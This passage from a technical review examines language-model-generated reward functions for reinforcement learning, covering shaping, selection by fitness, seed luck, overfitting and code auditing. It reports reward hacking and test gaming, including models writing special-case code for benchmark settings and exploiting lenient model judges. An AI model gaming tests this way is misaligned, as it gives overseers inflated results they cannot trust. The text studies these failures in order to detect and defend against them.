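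The argument requires the discounted potential at the end of an attempt to shrink to nothing, which happens if the attempt goes on for ever but not if it stops after a few steps. In the test problem, finishing takes two steps and is worth 0.90, with a discount factor of 0.9. Setting the potential to 1 everywhere changed this value to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the discounted potential left at the end. This leftover potential can change which policy is best. If the final state had a potential of −10 and the others 0, finishing would be worth −7.2, while staying at the start for ever would be worth −1. Ratings between 0 and 1 rule out negative potentials, but an attempt that ends in failure could still keep the credit for a highly rated last state. Setting the final potential to zero avoids the problem.

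Changing subgoals causes a similar defect. The paper's formula rates the old and new states against the same subgoal. Suppose the agent has just picked up the key, so its rating is 1 for "get the key" and 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The next payment subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, which leaves 0.8 as a bonus for completing the first subgoal. This may be harmless if each subgoal comes up once, but the system also revises its plan at intervals, and each change of subgoal can leave another remainder. The payments would cancel again if the formula rated the new state against the new subgoal.

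There is no evidence yet on how well the method trains agents. In the paper's only training experiment, on a 6×6 DoorKey grid, the researchers switched the shaping off because running the language model at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The rest of the system succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, compared with 28.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from three short runs and is very uncertain. The model's plans contained subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", but the program that checked for completed subgoals looked for phrases like "unlock the door". It therefore never marked a subgoal complete, and the agent stayed on its first one throughout.

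### What a potential cannot fix

Potential-based shaping does not prevent mismatches between the reward code and the environment's interface. A potential computed from the wrong variable leaves the best policy unchanged, but it gives the agent no useful guidance and may lead it away from the goal for a long time.

Noisy terms can also remain a problem. Training failed with a term that rewarded a pot's upward speed. If downward speed counts as negative, the term adds up over an attempt to the height gained. It is therefore close to a potential-based term with height as the potential, and moving the pot up and down earns nothing overall.

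The guarantee also depends on a sound original reward. DoorKey provides one by rewarding the agent for reaching the goal. When a language model writes the entire reward, as in Eureka, putting the shaping terms in this form preserves only what the model wrote as the main reward, including any mistakes.

Potential-based shaping also cannot add a requirement that the main reward lacks. A penalty for pressing too hard on a patient's arm is meant to change which policy is best, but if the penalty were potential-based, the robot would receive an offsetting reward when it let go.

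## Selecting rewards by training results

A search like Eureka removes many faulty rewards without anyone reading the code. A reward for walking in circles leads to a low success rate, so the search drops it. But the search uses the fitness, F, to identify bad policies, so it can favour a faulty reward when F is wrong.

People also select rewards by training results. Researchers behind eight papers on autonomous driving told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight papers had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way. Eureka differs in scale, trying up to 400 rewards per task, while participants in the 2023 paper's experiment each tried about four in an hour.

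### The argument for hidden selection pressure

The concern about these searches rests on three premises:

1. The outer loop keeps the rewards that lead to the highest F.
2. F differs from what the designer wants.
3. Some rewards raise F through that difference.

If all three hold, the search favours those rewards, even if no model intends to cheat.

Eureka keeps the highest-scoring reward in each round and passes only its code and training report to the next, so whatever made that reward score highest also influences the next sixteen candidates. Text2Reward and CARD don't rank their candidates, so the argument about selection applies to them only weakly. RDA ranks candidates by a VLM's scores, so the VLM's mistakes affect the selection instead of the benchmark's.

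F almost always differs from intent, but selection uses only the ranking, so the difference does harm only if F puts some policies in the wrong order. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the harmless example of a score that equals the true value plus a constant, which still ranks everything correctly. Lee and colleagues, who built RDA to address the harmful case, write that searches guided by success rate often produce policies that reach the goal but follow the instruction poorly. The humanoid benchmark that gives high scores for hopping backwards is an even clearer example of harm.

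The search also has to find a reward that exploits the error, and a longer search is more likely to find a rare one. If one candidate in a hundred exploits the error and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of n does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 candidates, 55% for 80 and 98% for 400.

Finally, the exploiting reward has to score higher on F than the other candidates. If F is a success rate and several policies that do the task as intended already succeed every time, a shortcut cannot score higher. If F has no fixed maximum, as with running speed, there is more room for a more extreme policy to score higher.

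None of these steps requires intent. Wahi points out that keeping the high-scoring candidates can be enough to concentrate a search on the scorer's errors. However, the language model in Eureka receives the fitness values after every round and writes the next rewards in response, so it could also aim at the measure directly.

### Luck

A reward can also be selected by luck. Training twice with the same reward produces two different policies, because the network starts from random values and the simulator includes random events. A number called the seed determines this randomness.

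Suppose all candidates are equally good, with an average success rate of 60%. Results from single training runs are normally distributed around this average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The table gives the expected highest score in a search.

| Candidates | Lead of the best over the average | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 16 (one round of Eureka) | 1.8 standard deviations | 78% |
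| 80 (one search) | 2.4 standard deviations | 84% |
| 400 (five searches) | 3.0 standard deviations | 90% |

The winner is no better than the others. Retraining it with fresh seeds exposes this, because the average returns to 60%.

Real candidates differ in quality, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If quality and luck are both normally distributed, the expected fraction of the lead due to luck equals luck's share of the total variance. In the puzzle games studied by Wang and colleagues, differences between rewards accounted for 96% of the variance on DoorKey and 50% on KeyCorridor. Luck would therefore make up very roughly 4% of the winner's lead on DoorKey and 50% on KeyCorridor.

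Luck in training matters less to someone who needs a policy than to someone who needs a reward. The designer can keep a policy that turned out well by chance, but the reward that produced it may not produce another good one. A policy can also score well in testing because it happened to get easy starting positions. In that case it is worse than its score suggests, and more test attempts will show that.

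### Searching on a single seed

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, measured how well winning rewards perform on new seeds. Their system, LEARN-Opt, searches much as Eureka does but also writes its own fitness measure. They trained every candidate with the same seed, then retrained each search's winner with that seed and four new ones. The table shows averages over ten searches of 40 candidates each, first for the search seed and then for the new seeds.

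| Task and measure | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with a given measure | Default reward, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 5.28 → 5.55 | 6.27 → 5.30 | 8.12 → 7.01 | 7.04 |
| Humanoid, speed | 4.14 → 3.99 | 4.93 → 4.46 | 5.33 → 4.53 | 5.79 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.01 → 0.07 | 0.36 → 0.15 | 0.38 → 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.45 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.42 |

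Both versions of LEARN-Opt did worse on new seeds in all four tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls write that this "could indicate" overfitting to the search seed, meaning that the rewards suit that seed's particular random events.

Chance alone could explain the largest drop in speed, from 8.12 to 7.01 for the ant. The default reward's results on this task had a standard deviation of 0.71 between seeds. By luck, the best of 40 equally good candidates would score about 2.2 standard deviations above their average, which would be 1.5 here.

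Eureka's results are less clear. Its rewards did better on new seeds than during selection for the ant and cabinet tasks, which would be unexpected if they had been selected by luck. But these differences are small compared with the variation between its ten searches.

### Errors that survive retraining

New seeds can't remove an error in the measure itself. The fitness that a search records for a candidate has three parts:

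measured fitness = value to the designer + error of the measure + luck.

Suppose the three parts vary independently between candidates, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured fitness then has a standard deviation of √300, or about 17, and the best of 16 candidates leads the average by about 31 points, with each part contributing about 10 on average. Retraining removes the luck, so the lead falls to about 20. This lead persists in every new run, but only half of it is useful to the designer. Errors that are zero for most rewards and very large for a few would make up more of the lead as the search gets longer.

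Eureka's final test uses five new training runs to reduce the effect of luck, but Ma and colleagues score those runs with the same F that selected the reward, so the test doesn't catch errors in F. If F doesn't measure how hard a robot hand squeezes, a reward that encourages a crushing grip will score as well in the new runs as it did in the search.

Counting only each run's best checkpoint also reintroduces some luck into the result. If the ten checkpoints were equally good and their test errors independent, this would inflate the result by about 1.5 standard deviations of test error.

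### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward may also work only with the algorithm and settings used to select it. Retraining with new seeds doesn't reveal this, because the algorithm and settings stay the same. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it does better than another reward under the settings used to select it but worse over a wider range of settings.

They tested this with a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty animal. A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Each number could take nine values, and 5,196 rewards remained after the researchers removed those that were obviously wrong. They trained ten agents under each reward with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, then ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training.

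Changing one setting produced an almost unrelated ranking of the rewards. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means two randomly chosen rewards kept their order about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11.

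One reward gave 0.1 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents averaged roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99.

Rankings also changed between algorithms. In a test of 107 rewards written by people, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth.

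Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen (53%) submitted a reward that failed to express the task. Under these rewards, even an agent that planned almost perfectly would have eaten less often than it should in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants rated how good each state was without considering how rewards add up. Under one reward, the best strategy was to stay at the water and drink forever.

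The overfitting test covered the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier rewards clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In an extreme case, a participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

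However, the 68% comes from a strict test. An earlier reward counted as clearly better if, with at least one of the three algorithms, it added 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, an average of four steps per 200-step attempt. The study's measure also favours fast learning, so some of the reshuffled rewards might have led to equally good policies in the end. All the results come from one small grid world.

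Eureka's final test uses the same algorithm and settings as its search, so it can't detect this kind of overfitting. The overfitting does no harm if the designer only wants one good policy, but it matters if someone later uses the reward with another algorithm or to compare algorithms.

### A close analogue in GPU programs

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied selection pressure on programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The search resembles Eureka's, although it selects GPU programs rather than reward functions. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 rewrote a program, and the search kept the new version if it ran faster on a few measured settings. Gallego then tested the winner once on a setting that the search had not used. The instructions asked for programs that worked in general, and nothing told the models to game the test.

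In 53 cases, the winner was at least 5% faster than the original program on the measured settings. In 16 of these, the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program was tuned for the measured settings and slow elsewhere | 9 |
| It gave wrong answers in code that the search had never run | 2 |
| Its method suited the measured settings but not new ones | 3 |
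| Nothing; the held-out setting left no room for a speed-up | 2 |

On one cryptography task, the parameter d was 2 in all the measured settings, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate fast path for d = 2. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out setting, where d was 3.

In its note for this change, the model called d = 2 "the benchmark case", so it was knowingly aiming at the test, even if it did not intend to cheat. In another case, the feedback alone shaped the program, which ran at about a third of the original speed in the held-out mode, a mode the model never mentioned in its reasoning over ten rounds.

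Gallego ran only one search per model on each task, so the overall failure rate of 30% is a rough figure. Gallego repeated three of the searches. In the d = 2 task, the new winner was again slower on the held-out setting, although it used a different shortcut. In another repeat, the original gain didn't recur at all.

GPU programs are an imperfect analogy for reward functions. A GPU program runs during the test and can check which setting it has been given, but a reward function affects the test only through the policy it trained, which may be unable to tell one test from another. The three cases in which the method suited only the measured settings are closer to robotics, where a policy may work only with the simulator's exact friction. Gallego's study measured the right thing, speed, over too narrow a range of tests, whereas a robot's fitness score may measure the wrong thing.

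### How far a score can inflate

Gallego also derived a limit on how misleading such a score can be. The true score is a program's average over all the settings it might meet, and the measured score is its average over the N settings in the test. Each piece of feedback reveals something about those N settings, and the model can use it to fit them. If the search returns k bits of feedback (k yes-or-no answers), then with 95% probability no candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

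r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N),

where B is the range of possible scores. The formula assumes that the test settings are a random sample.

Ten rounds of "better" or "worse" feedback give the model 10 bits of information. With three test settings, the margin of error r is 1.33 times the full score range B, so the measured score provides no guarantee. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 if the model received exact scores instead.

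If Eureka's reports revealed only which of 16 candidates won, they would return log₂16 = 4 bits per round, or 20 bits over five rounds. By the same formula, a guarantee to within a tenth of the range would take almost 900 independent test conditions. The actual reports contain much more than the winner's identity.

The formula gives a worst case, but a program can inflate its score with very little feedback. In one of Gallego's examples, 48 tests fall into 12 types that are equally common in the long run. A program that recognises the types can use six yes-or-no answers to find which type in each of six pairs happens to be more common among the 48 tests. It then does well on that type and badly on the other. Its true score stays the same, but in simulations its measured score rose by 14 points out of 100.

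More test settings reduce this kind of inflation, but they don't correct a fitness function that measures the wrong thing. A million tests would bring r close to zero but wouldn't add force to a fitness function that omits it.

### When refinement repairs a reward

A small student project at Stanford found that refinement can make rewards more accurate. GPT-4o wrote a reward for a robot arm that had to slide an object to a target. The reward penalised distance from the target and large movements but gave no bonus for success, so stopping nearby earned almost as much as finishing. The policy trained on this reward succeeded in 14% of attempts, and the correlation between an attempt's total reward and its success was 0.28. Eureka-style refinement raised the success rate to 64% and the correlation to 0.87. On a task of picking up an object and placing it, success rose from 37% to 52% and the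 correlation from 0.88 to 0.96.

The students found less reward hacking than they had expected. Their evidence comes from only two simulated tasks, and each correlation is based on a different policy's attempts, so the correlations are harder to compare. Still, the improvement on the sliding task is large.

This result doesn't contradict the argument about selection pressure. The correlation compares the reward with measured success, and selecting by success should bring those two closer together. The argument is about the gap between measured success and what the designer wants. The project has some evidence on that gap too, because the students also recorded how often the arm moved abruptly. They compared the refined reward with three variants meant to make the policy safer:

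| Version | Pick and place: success | Pick and place: abrupt movements | Slide: success | Slide: abrupt movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined reward | 52% | 24.4% | 64% | 14.3% |
| Policy kept close to a reference policy | 93% | 57.5% | 58% | 9.9% |
| Lowest of three generated rewards | 4% | 0.0% | 52% | 9.5% |
| Penalties for rough motion | 3% | 0.1% | 62% | 4.8% |

On both tasks, a search that ranked these four versions by success would choose the one with the most abrupt movements. On the sliding task, it would reject the version with penalties because of a two-point difference in success, even though that version had a third as many abrupt movements. With 100 test attempts per policy, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

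Refinement repairs a reward as long as the reward falls short of F and the model can still find legitimate improvements. It turns into gaming when the easiest remaining way to raise F is one the designer wouldn't want. In three of Gallego's searches, the measured and held-out scores rose together until a shortcut entered the program. After that, the measured score kept rising while the held-out score fell.

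A reward search might follow the same course, but the evidence is indirect. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured a slight drift away from the human reference. The drift was statistically significant in ten of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, while in one the reward moved significantly closer to the reference. The drift alone isn't a sign of gaming, since a reward can differ from the reference and still produce good behaviour.

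### Defences

The most direct defence is a measure that the search never uses, such as contact force, abruptness or human ratings. The separate Assistax reward for human preferences was such a measure for the policy that pressed too hard on a patient's arm. The hidden measure should be as detailed as the fitness. All nine of Gallego's tuned programs gave correct answers on the held-out setting, but eight ran slower there than the original program. A test of correctness alone would not have detected the slowdown.

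A hidden measure is useful only while it is not used to select results. If a designer repeats the search several times and keeps the result with the best hidden score, that score has become part of F. Information about the hidden measure can also leak to the model. Three of Gallego's task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, that code disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's program had run 2.31 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting. In the repeated search, its program ran at 0.68 times the original speed.

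Training each candidate with several seeds and in different layouts helps identify rewards that succeed by luck or only in a narrow range of conditions. In the earlier example, using five seeds per candidate would reduce the lead that the best of 16 gains by luck from 18 points to 8. It would also increase Eureka's training runs per task from 400 to 2,000, so it may be more practical to retrain only the leading few candidates. Layout made a difference in Booth and colleagues' study, where 25 of the 30 submitted rewards worked with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked with them in opposite corners.

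Designers can also look for test environments that expose a reward's flaws. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses the designer's next test environment. With simulated designers, it recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. One useful environment, a road with only two other vehicles, looked easy but made the self-driving car crash.

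Limiting the feedback gives the model less information to fit, but also less to use in fixing the reward, which may be why Eureka did worse without the values of individual reward components. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried a milder change, renaming the fitness metric in the prompt. This had no clear effect on benchmark scores, and the study didn't test whether it affected gaming.

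Instructions are also easy to get around. One of Gallego's tasks prohibited building fixed values into the program. The winning program met this rule by reading the value while it ran, but then switched to special code for the value used in the test.

Limiting the feedback given to the language model affects only the reward functions it writes. Even if the model never received a score, choosing the best of 400 reward functions by F would still favour those that benefit from F's errors.

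## Whether people can audit reward code

A person who reads the winning code might notice a fault that the search rewarded. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage of Eureka, because many earlier methods had a model return only a number that nobody could interpret. But readable code is safer than a learned reward model only if the text shows everything that earns reward, and if a reader can foresee its effect on training and spot its faults before training starts. Review also has to keep pace with the number of candidates.

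### A short function to review

One of the cube rewards that Ma and colleagues print makes a good test. In condensed form, it reads:

```python
s = dot(cube_rotation, target_rotation)
m = min(s, 1 - s)                # meant to lie between 0 and 1
turn = exp(-0.5 * m)
close = distance < 0.1           # 1 or 0 for each fingertip
touch = mean(exp(-10 * distance * close))
penalty = 0.5 * (1 - product(close))
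reward = turn * touch - penalty
```

Here `distance` is the distance in metres from each of the five fingertips to the centre of the cube. Every line seems to have a sensible purpose. The code rewards turning the cube to its target and keeping the fingertips near the cube, and it subtracts 0.5 unless all five are within 10 centimetres of the centre.

Checking a few values shows that it does something else. For a perfectly aligned cube, s can be 1 or −1, because opposite signs describe the same rotation. `turn` is 1 when s is 1, but 1.65 when s is −1. A cube half a turn away from its target also gets 1. The comment about the range is wrong too, since m can fall to −1.

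The `touch` line contains a worse mistake. When a fingertip is more than 10 centimetres away, `close` is 0 and the exponential equals 1, its highest value. At 5 centimetres, the exponential is only 0.61. With `turn` at 1, a hand therefore gets more reward when all five fingertips are beyond 10 centimetres (1 − 0.5 = 0.50) than when all five are at 8 centimetres (0.45).

A patient reader can therefore find real faults in seven lines of reward code without training a policy. This reward still beat the human-written one by 45%, although the same reader would probably have predicted that the hand would spread its fingers and leave the cube on the palm.

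The mistakes may have mattered less than they seem to. If s is positive as often as it is negative, turning the cube towards its target raises `turn` in about 70% of random orientations. If at least one fingertip is usually out of range, the penalty is nearly constant and changes in the reward come mostly from `turn`. Reading the code isn't enough to confirm either explanation, and someone would have to correct one line at a time and retrain after each change.

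### What the text leaves out

The effect of a reward also depends on settings outside its code. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small grid world where a large treasure gives 10 points and a small one gives 1. One of the paper's deliberate bugs lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure two steps beyond a small one is then worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 compared with the small one's 1, so the agent chooses the small one. A reviewer who saw only the reward values would not find this bug.

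Auditors can also overlook missing terms, because there is no line of code to notice. A checklist helps. Knox and colleagues wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on autonomous driving. They found several problems that recurred across the publications. Experts had written and published these rewards, so the checks found faults that ordinary review had missed.

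But some of the questions are hard to answer, such as whether the reward encourages behaviour that the designer doesn't want. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers this impractical to verify by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic validation instead.

### Foreseeing which fault a policy will exploit

Even a complete list of faults doesn't tell a reviewer which one will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with language models that grade answers to mathematics problems. These judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 such patterns. They also measured how often the policy produced the pattern before reinforcement learning began, and multiplied the two:

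exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those accepted.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step.

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the main training runs. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the judge's most frequent mistake in only six. The researchers had already trained the policies to produce these patterns, because the original policy produced them too rarely. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often exploitation happens without that earlier training.

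Reward code has no acceptance rate of this kind, but the same reasoning applies. Whether a robot hand learns to spread its fingers depends partly on what it happens to try early in training, which a reviewer cannot learn from the code alone. Sampling the starting policy would supply some of that information, but the outcome would still depend partly on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the point at which reward hacking took over in coding tasks varied substantially between repeated runs, and that the initial rate of hacking did not determine it.

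### When an unfamiliar reward works

Eureka's rewards mostly scored better than the human-written ones, though the two correlated only weakly and, in a few cases, negatively. Ma and colleagues compared the rewards' values rather than their code because programs that look different can compute the same thing. They suggest that human rewards are further from ideal on hard tasks, and that the negatively correlated rewards reveal counterintuitive design principles.

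The cube function above is one of the negative cases. Its oddities look more like coding mistakes than like principles. The other printed example, for opening a cabinet drawer, has a correlation of −0.30 and is easier to understand. It adds two terms for gripping the handle, neither of which can exceed 1, to

exp(20 × drawer opening in metres).

The reward term for opening the drawer is 1 when the drawer is closed, 7.4 when it is open ten centimetres and about 2,440 at 39 centimetres, where the benchmark counts a success. A reviewer looking for mismatched scales would reject the function, but the mismatch seems harmless here because the term that outweighs the others measures the task itself.

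A low correlation can also be superficial. Adding a potential-based shaping term changes the reward at every step and leaves the best policy the same. EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows for this. It first converts both rewards to a standard form without potential-based shaping. It then turns their correlation ρ over a set of steps into a distance:

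D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance ranges from 0, when two reward functions agree perfectly, to 1, when they are opposites. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to compare generated rewards with the reference rewards on steps taken by competent policies. On robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, while random rewards had a distance of 0.65. On four tasks with simple simulated bodies, the methods tested had distances between 0.3 and 0.45, or correlations of about 0.8 to 0.6. The generated rewards matched the reference rewards much more closely than Ma and colleagues found. Shaping may explain only part of the gap, because the tasks and the language model were different, and Ma and colleagues included the clumsy steps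 from early training.

The distance was almost unrelated to the benchmark score, so it doesn't indicate a reward's quality. The method also needs a reference reward, which a designer with a new task doesn't have, and it can't detect differences that don't appear in the sampled steps. If no sampled policy presses hard on a patient's arm, the method may show no difference between a reward with a force penalty and one without it.

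An unfamiliar reward that works deserves neither special trust nor rejection. Its high score shows that it suits this fitness measure and this learner, not that it works for the reason given in its comments. The reviewer can test that reason by correcting the puzzling line and training again. If the fitness stays the same, the line was irrelevant. If the fitness drops, the policy depends on the line as originally written, and the reviewer should look at the policy's behaviour and measure what the fitness leaves out.

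### How well people judge and tune rewards

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) noted that researchers had no comprehensive way to measure how well people understand a reward function. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the more practical question of whether people can set a reward's weights correctly.

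The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, compares a reward with a person's choices between pairs of recorded attempts. For each pair, it checks whether the preferred attempt also has the higher return:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. If a reward agrees with 12 of a person's 15 choices and there are no ties, its TAC is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

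Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, tuned the weights of the eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They received a description and pseudocode for each term, along with 15 pairs of video clips and an expert's choice in each pair. After every change of weights, they saw the new return of each clip, and six of them also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final weights.

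| | Without TAC | With TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Landings on the pad | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Changes of weights, on average | 50 | 44 |

The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), and participants with TAC reported a 30% lower workload. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The group without TAC is more informative about auditing. Its five success rates averaged 20% with a standard error of 20 points, which is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. These experts understood every term and could check each pair themselves, but they still had trouble seeing what eight weights would do together. Their task was to tune a reward rather than find faults in one, so a reviewer of finished code might do better.

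A direct test would be to plant faults in reward code and count how many of them reviewers find. Rachum and colleagues have planned a similar benchmark, in which a language model acts as the programmer and has to repair a broken agent. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. Several of the planted faults are in the reward, such as a step penalty that makes the agent hover near small treasures. In one version, the model gets only the source code, the agent's parameters and the environment, with no tool that explains the agent's behaviour. The researchers expect that inspecting the code won't be enough, but the paper describes only the design and has no results yet.

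Related studies suggest that seeing an agent's rewards helps people find problems, but that many still go undetected. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people watched an agent play a strategy game. Only eight participants pointed out a bug that made the agent behave as if it were paranoid, and all eight had seen a display of the agent's rewards. Models also miss reward hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (January 2026), the best model tested, GPT-5.2, found 63% of the hacks in records of coding agents at work. Newer models may do better.

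Reading code worked well as an audit method in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026). The researchers read the programs that check whether software agents have completed a task, then added unwanted changes to see whether the checks would still pass. In five of the audited AppWorld task templates, repeating a write changes the data, and the tests for two of these accepted the duplicates. Adding one line per affected template to count the entries fixed this without rejecting any correct run. The researchers acknowledge that where they found loopholes partly reflects where they chose to look.

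### Tests that need no training

Unlike a reader, a test doesn't have to foresee what a policy will do. It only has to state a property that the reward should have. Two short tests would have exposed faults in Eureka's cube rewards:

- Reversing the sign of all four numbers in the cube's rotation should leave the reward unchanged. In the function above, it can change `turn` from 1 to 1.65.
- A penalty for spinning too fast should never shrink as speed rises.

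Reviewers can also use simple arithmetic to check whether a function's reward values are bounded. The cube function always returns a value between about −0.12 and 1.65, so no single step can outweigh all the others. The cabinet function fails this check at once. A designer can also use potential-based shaping, which is proven to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Comparing two versions line by line shows exactly what a revision added or removed, such as a deleted penalty.

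Tests can catch exploits as well as coding errors. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a language model's reward on deliberately bad answers before training on it. This caught three exploits in the paper's own draft of the reward, including one that let fluent reasoning earn reward without any calculation.

Such tests are weak because someone has to think of the bad example. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked that every candidate reward ran for one step and returned finite numbers. During development, it also tried a stricter check, which required a reward to score an expert's attempts above a random policy's, but this rejected none of about 600 candidates.

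Meeting that standard proves little, because the faulty DoorKey reward of 0.02 for every step forward would meet it too. An expert who finishes in 18 steps earns about 1.14, while a random agent that moves forward on half its steps earns at most about 1.0 unless it happens to reach the goal. A policy that walks forever would expose the fault, but neither the expert nor the random agent does this. Like CARD's check on stored attempts, TAC can judge a reward only on recorded behaviour.

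### The comparison with learned reward models

A learned reward model is a neural network fitted to human judgments, so it has no lines of code to correct and no comments to check against the code. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (*Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, 2020) tried to interpret such models with saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. They found that the models often relied on incidental features of the environment, and that the saliency methods often highlighted changes in reward that didn't matter.

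Auditors can still test a learned reward model by attacking it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to earn undeserved reward and a second network, the auditor, to detect this from the reward model's internal activity. They then reduced the reward for any answer the auditor flagged. For one language model, Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the rate of gaming on coding tasks from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share of correct programs rose slightly.

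The advantage of code is therefore narrower than the claim suggests. Anyone can run test cases on either reward code or a learned reward model. With code, a reviewer can also trace a failed test to a line, fix that line without changing the rest, and sometimes prove that the fix works for every input. However, a learned model may include a preference that nobody thought to write down.

### Keeping up with the search

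Reading every candidate is impractical in a large search. At five minutes each, Eureka's 400 candidates for a single task would take 33 hours to read. The main experiments in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained policies on roughly 55,000 rewards, which would take one person more than two years of full-time work to read at the same rate.

A reviewer could read just the winning reward function from each search, since the others are never used. This is a manageable amount of work, but it happens after the search has used its computation and selected for whatever raises F. Gaming may also leave no visible trace in the code. If the reviewer rejects winners until one looks acceptable, the search will tend to return rewards that look acceptable, whether or not they are.

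A language model can review every candidate reward. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for the game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes the reward code, starting with comments that explain its design. It then checks whether the code matches the explanation, follows the required format and accounts for the rules of the game. GPT-4 reviews the code up to three times and revises it after each review that finds a problem. According to the paper's pseudocode, a reward that fails the third review is revised once more and used in training without another check. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, the reviews may also miss errors that come from the model's own misunderstandings.

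The researchers also limited the size of the rewards. Each step can earn at most 1 for the final goal and 0.1 for progress. These limits rule out mismatched scales, but progress rewards can still add up over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 0.1 on every step forever gives a discounted total of 10, ten times as much as reaching the goal.

### Faults that appeared only in training

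In the search for diamonds in *Auto MC-Reward*, the critic approved a first reward that encouraged movement, and the agent learned to move back and forth on the spot. A careful reader could have caught this, because the code rewarded any movement, whether or not the agent got anywhere. The reward's author then changed it to favour places the agent had not yet visited.

The agent then kept dying in lava, although the reward already penalised lost health. Li and colleagues had another GPT-4 component examine the failed attempts, and on its advice the component writing the reward added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent responded by looking up or down so that the lava was out of view, which stopped it from exploring. It learned to turn aside and continue the search only after a further limit on the camera angle.

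That response is much harder to foresee from the code. The penalty was correct as written, but the agent could take an action that removed the lava from view without making itself any safer. Reading the code and running short tests work best for faults that show up in a single line or on a chosen input, such as a reversed sign, a term that dwarfs the others or a bonus that the agent can collect forever. Finding a fault that depends on what the policy discovers usually requires a training run and then a human or automated check of the result. If the fitness measure doesn't count the harm and the camera doesn't show it, the training run won't reveal it either.

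## Scoring success from images

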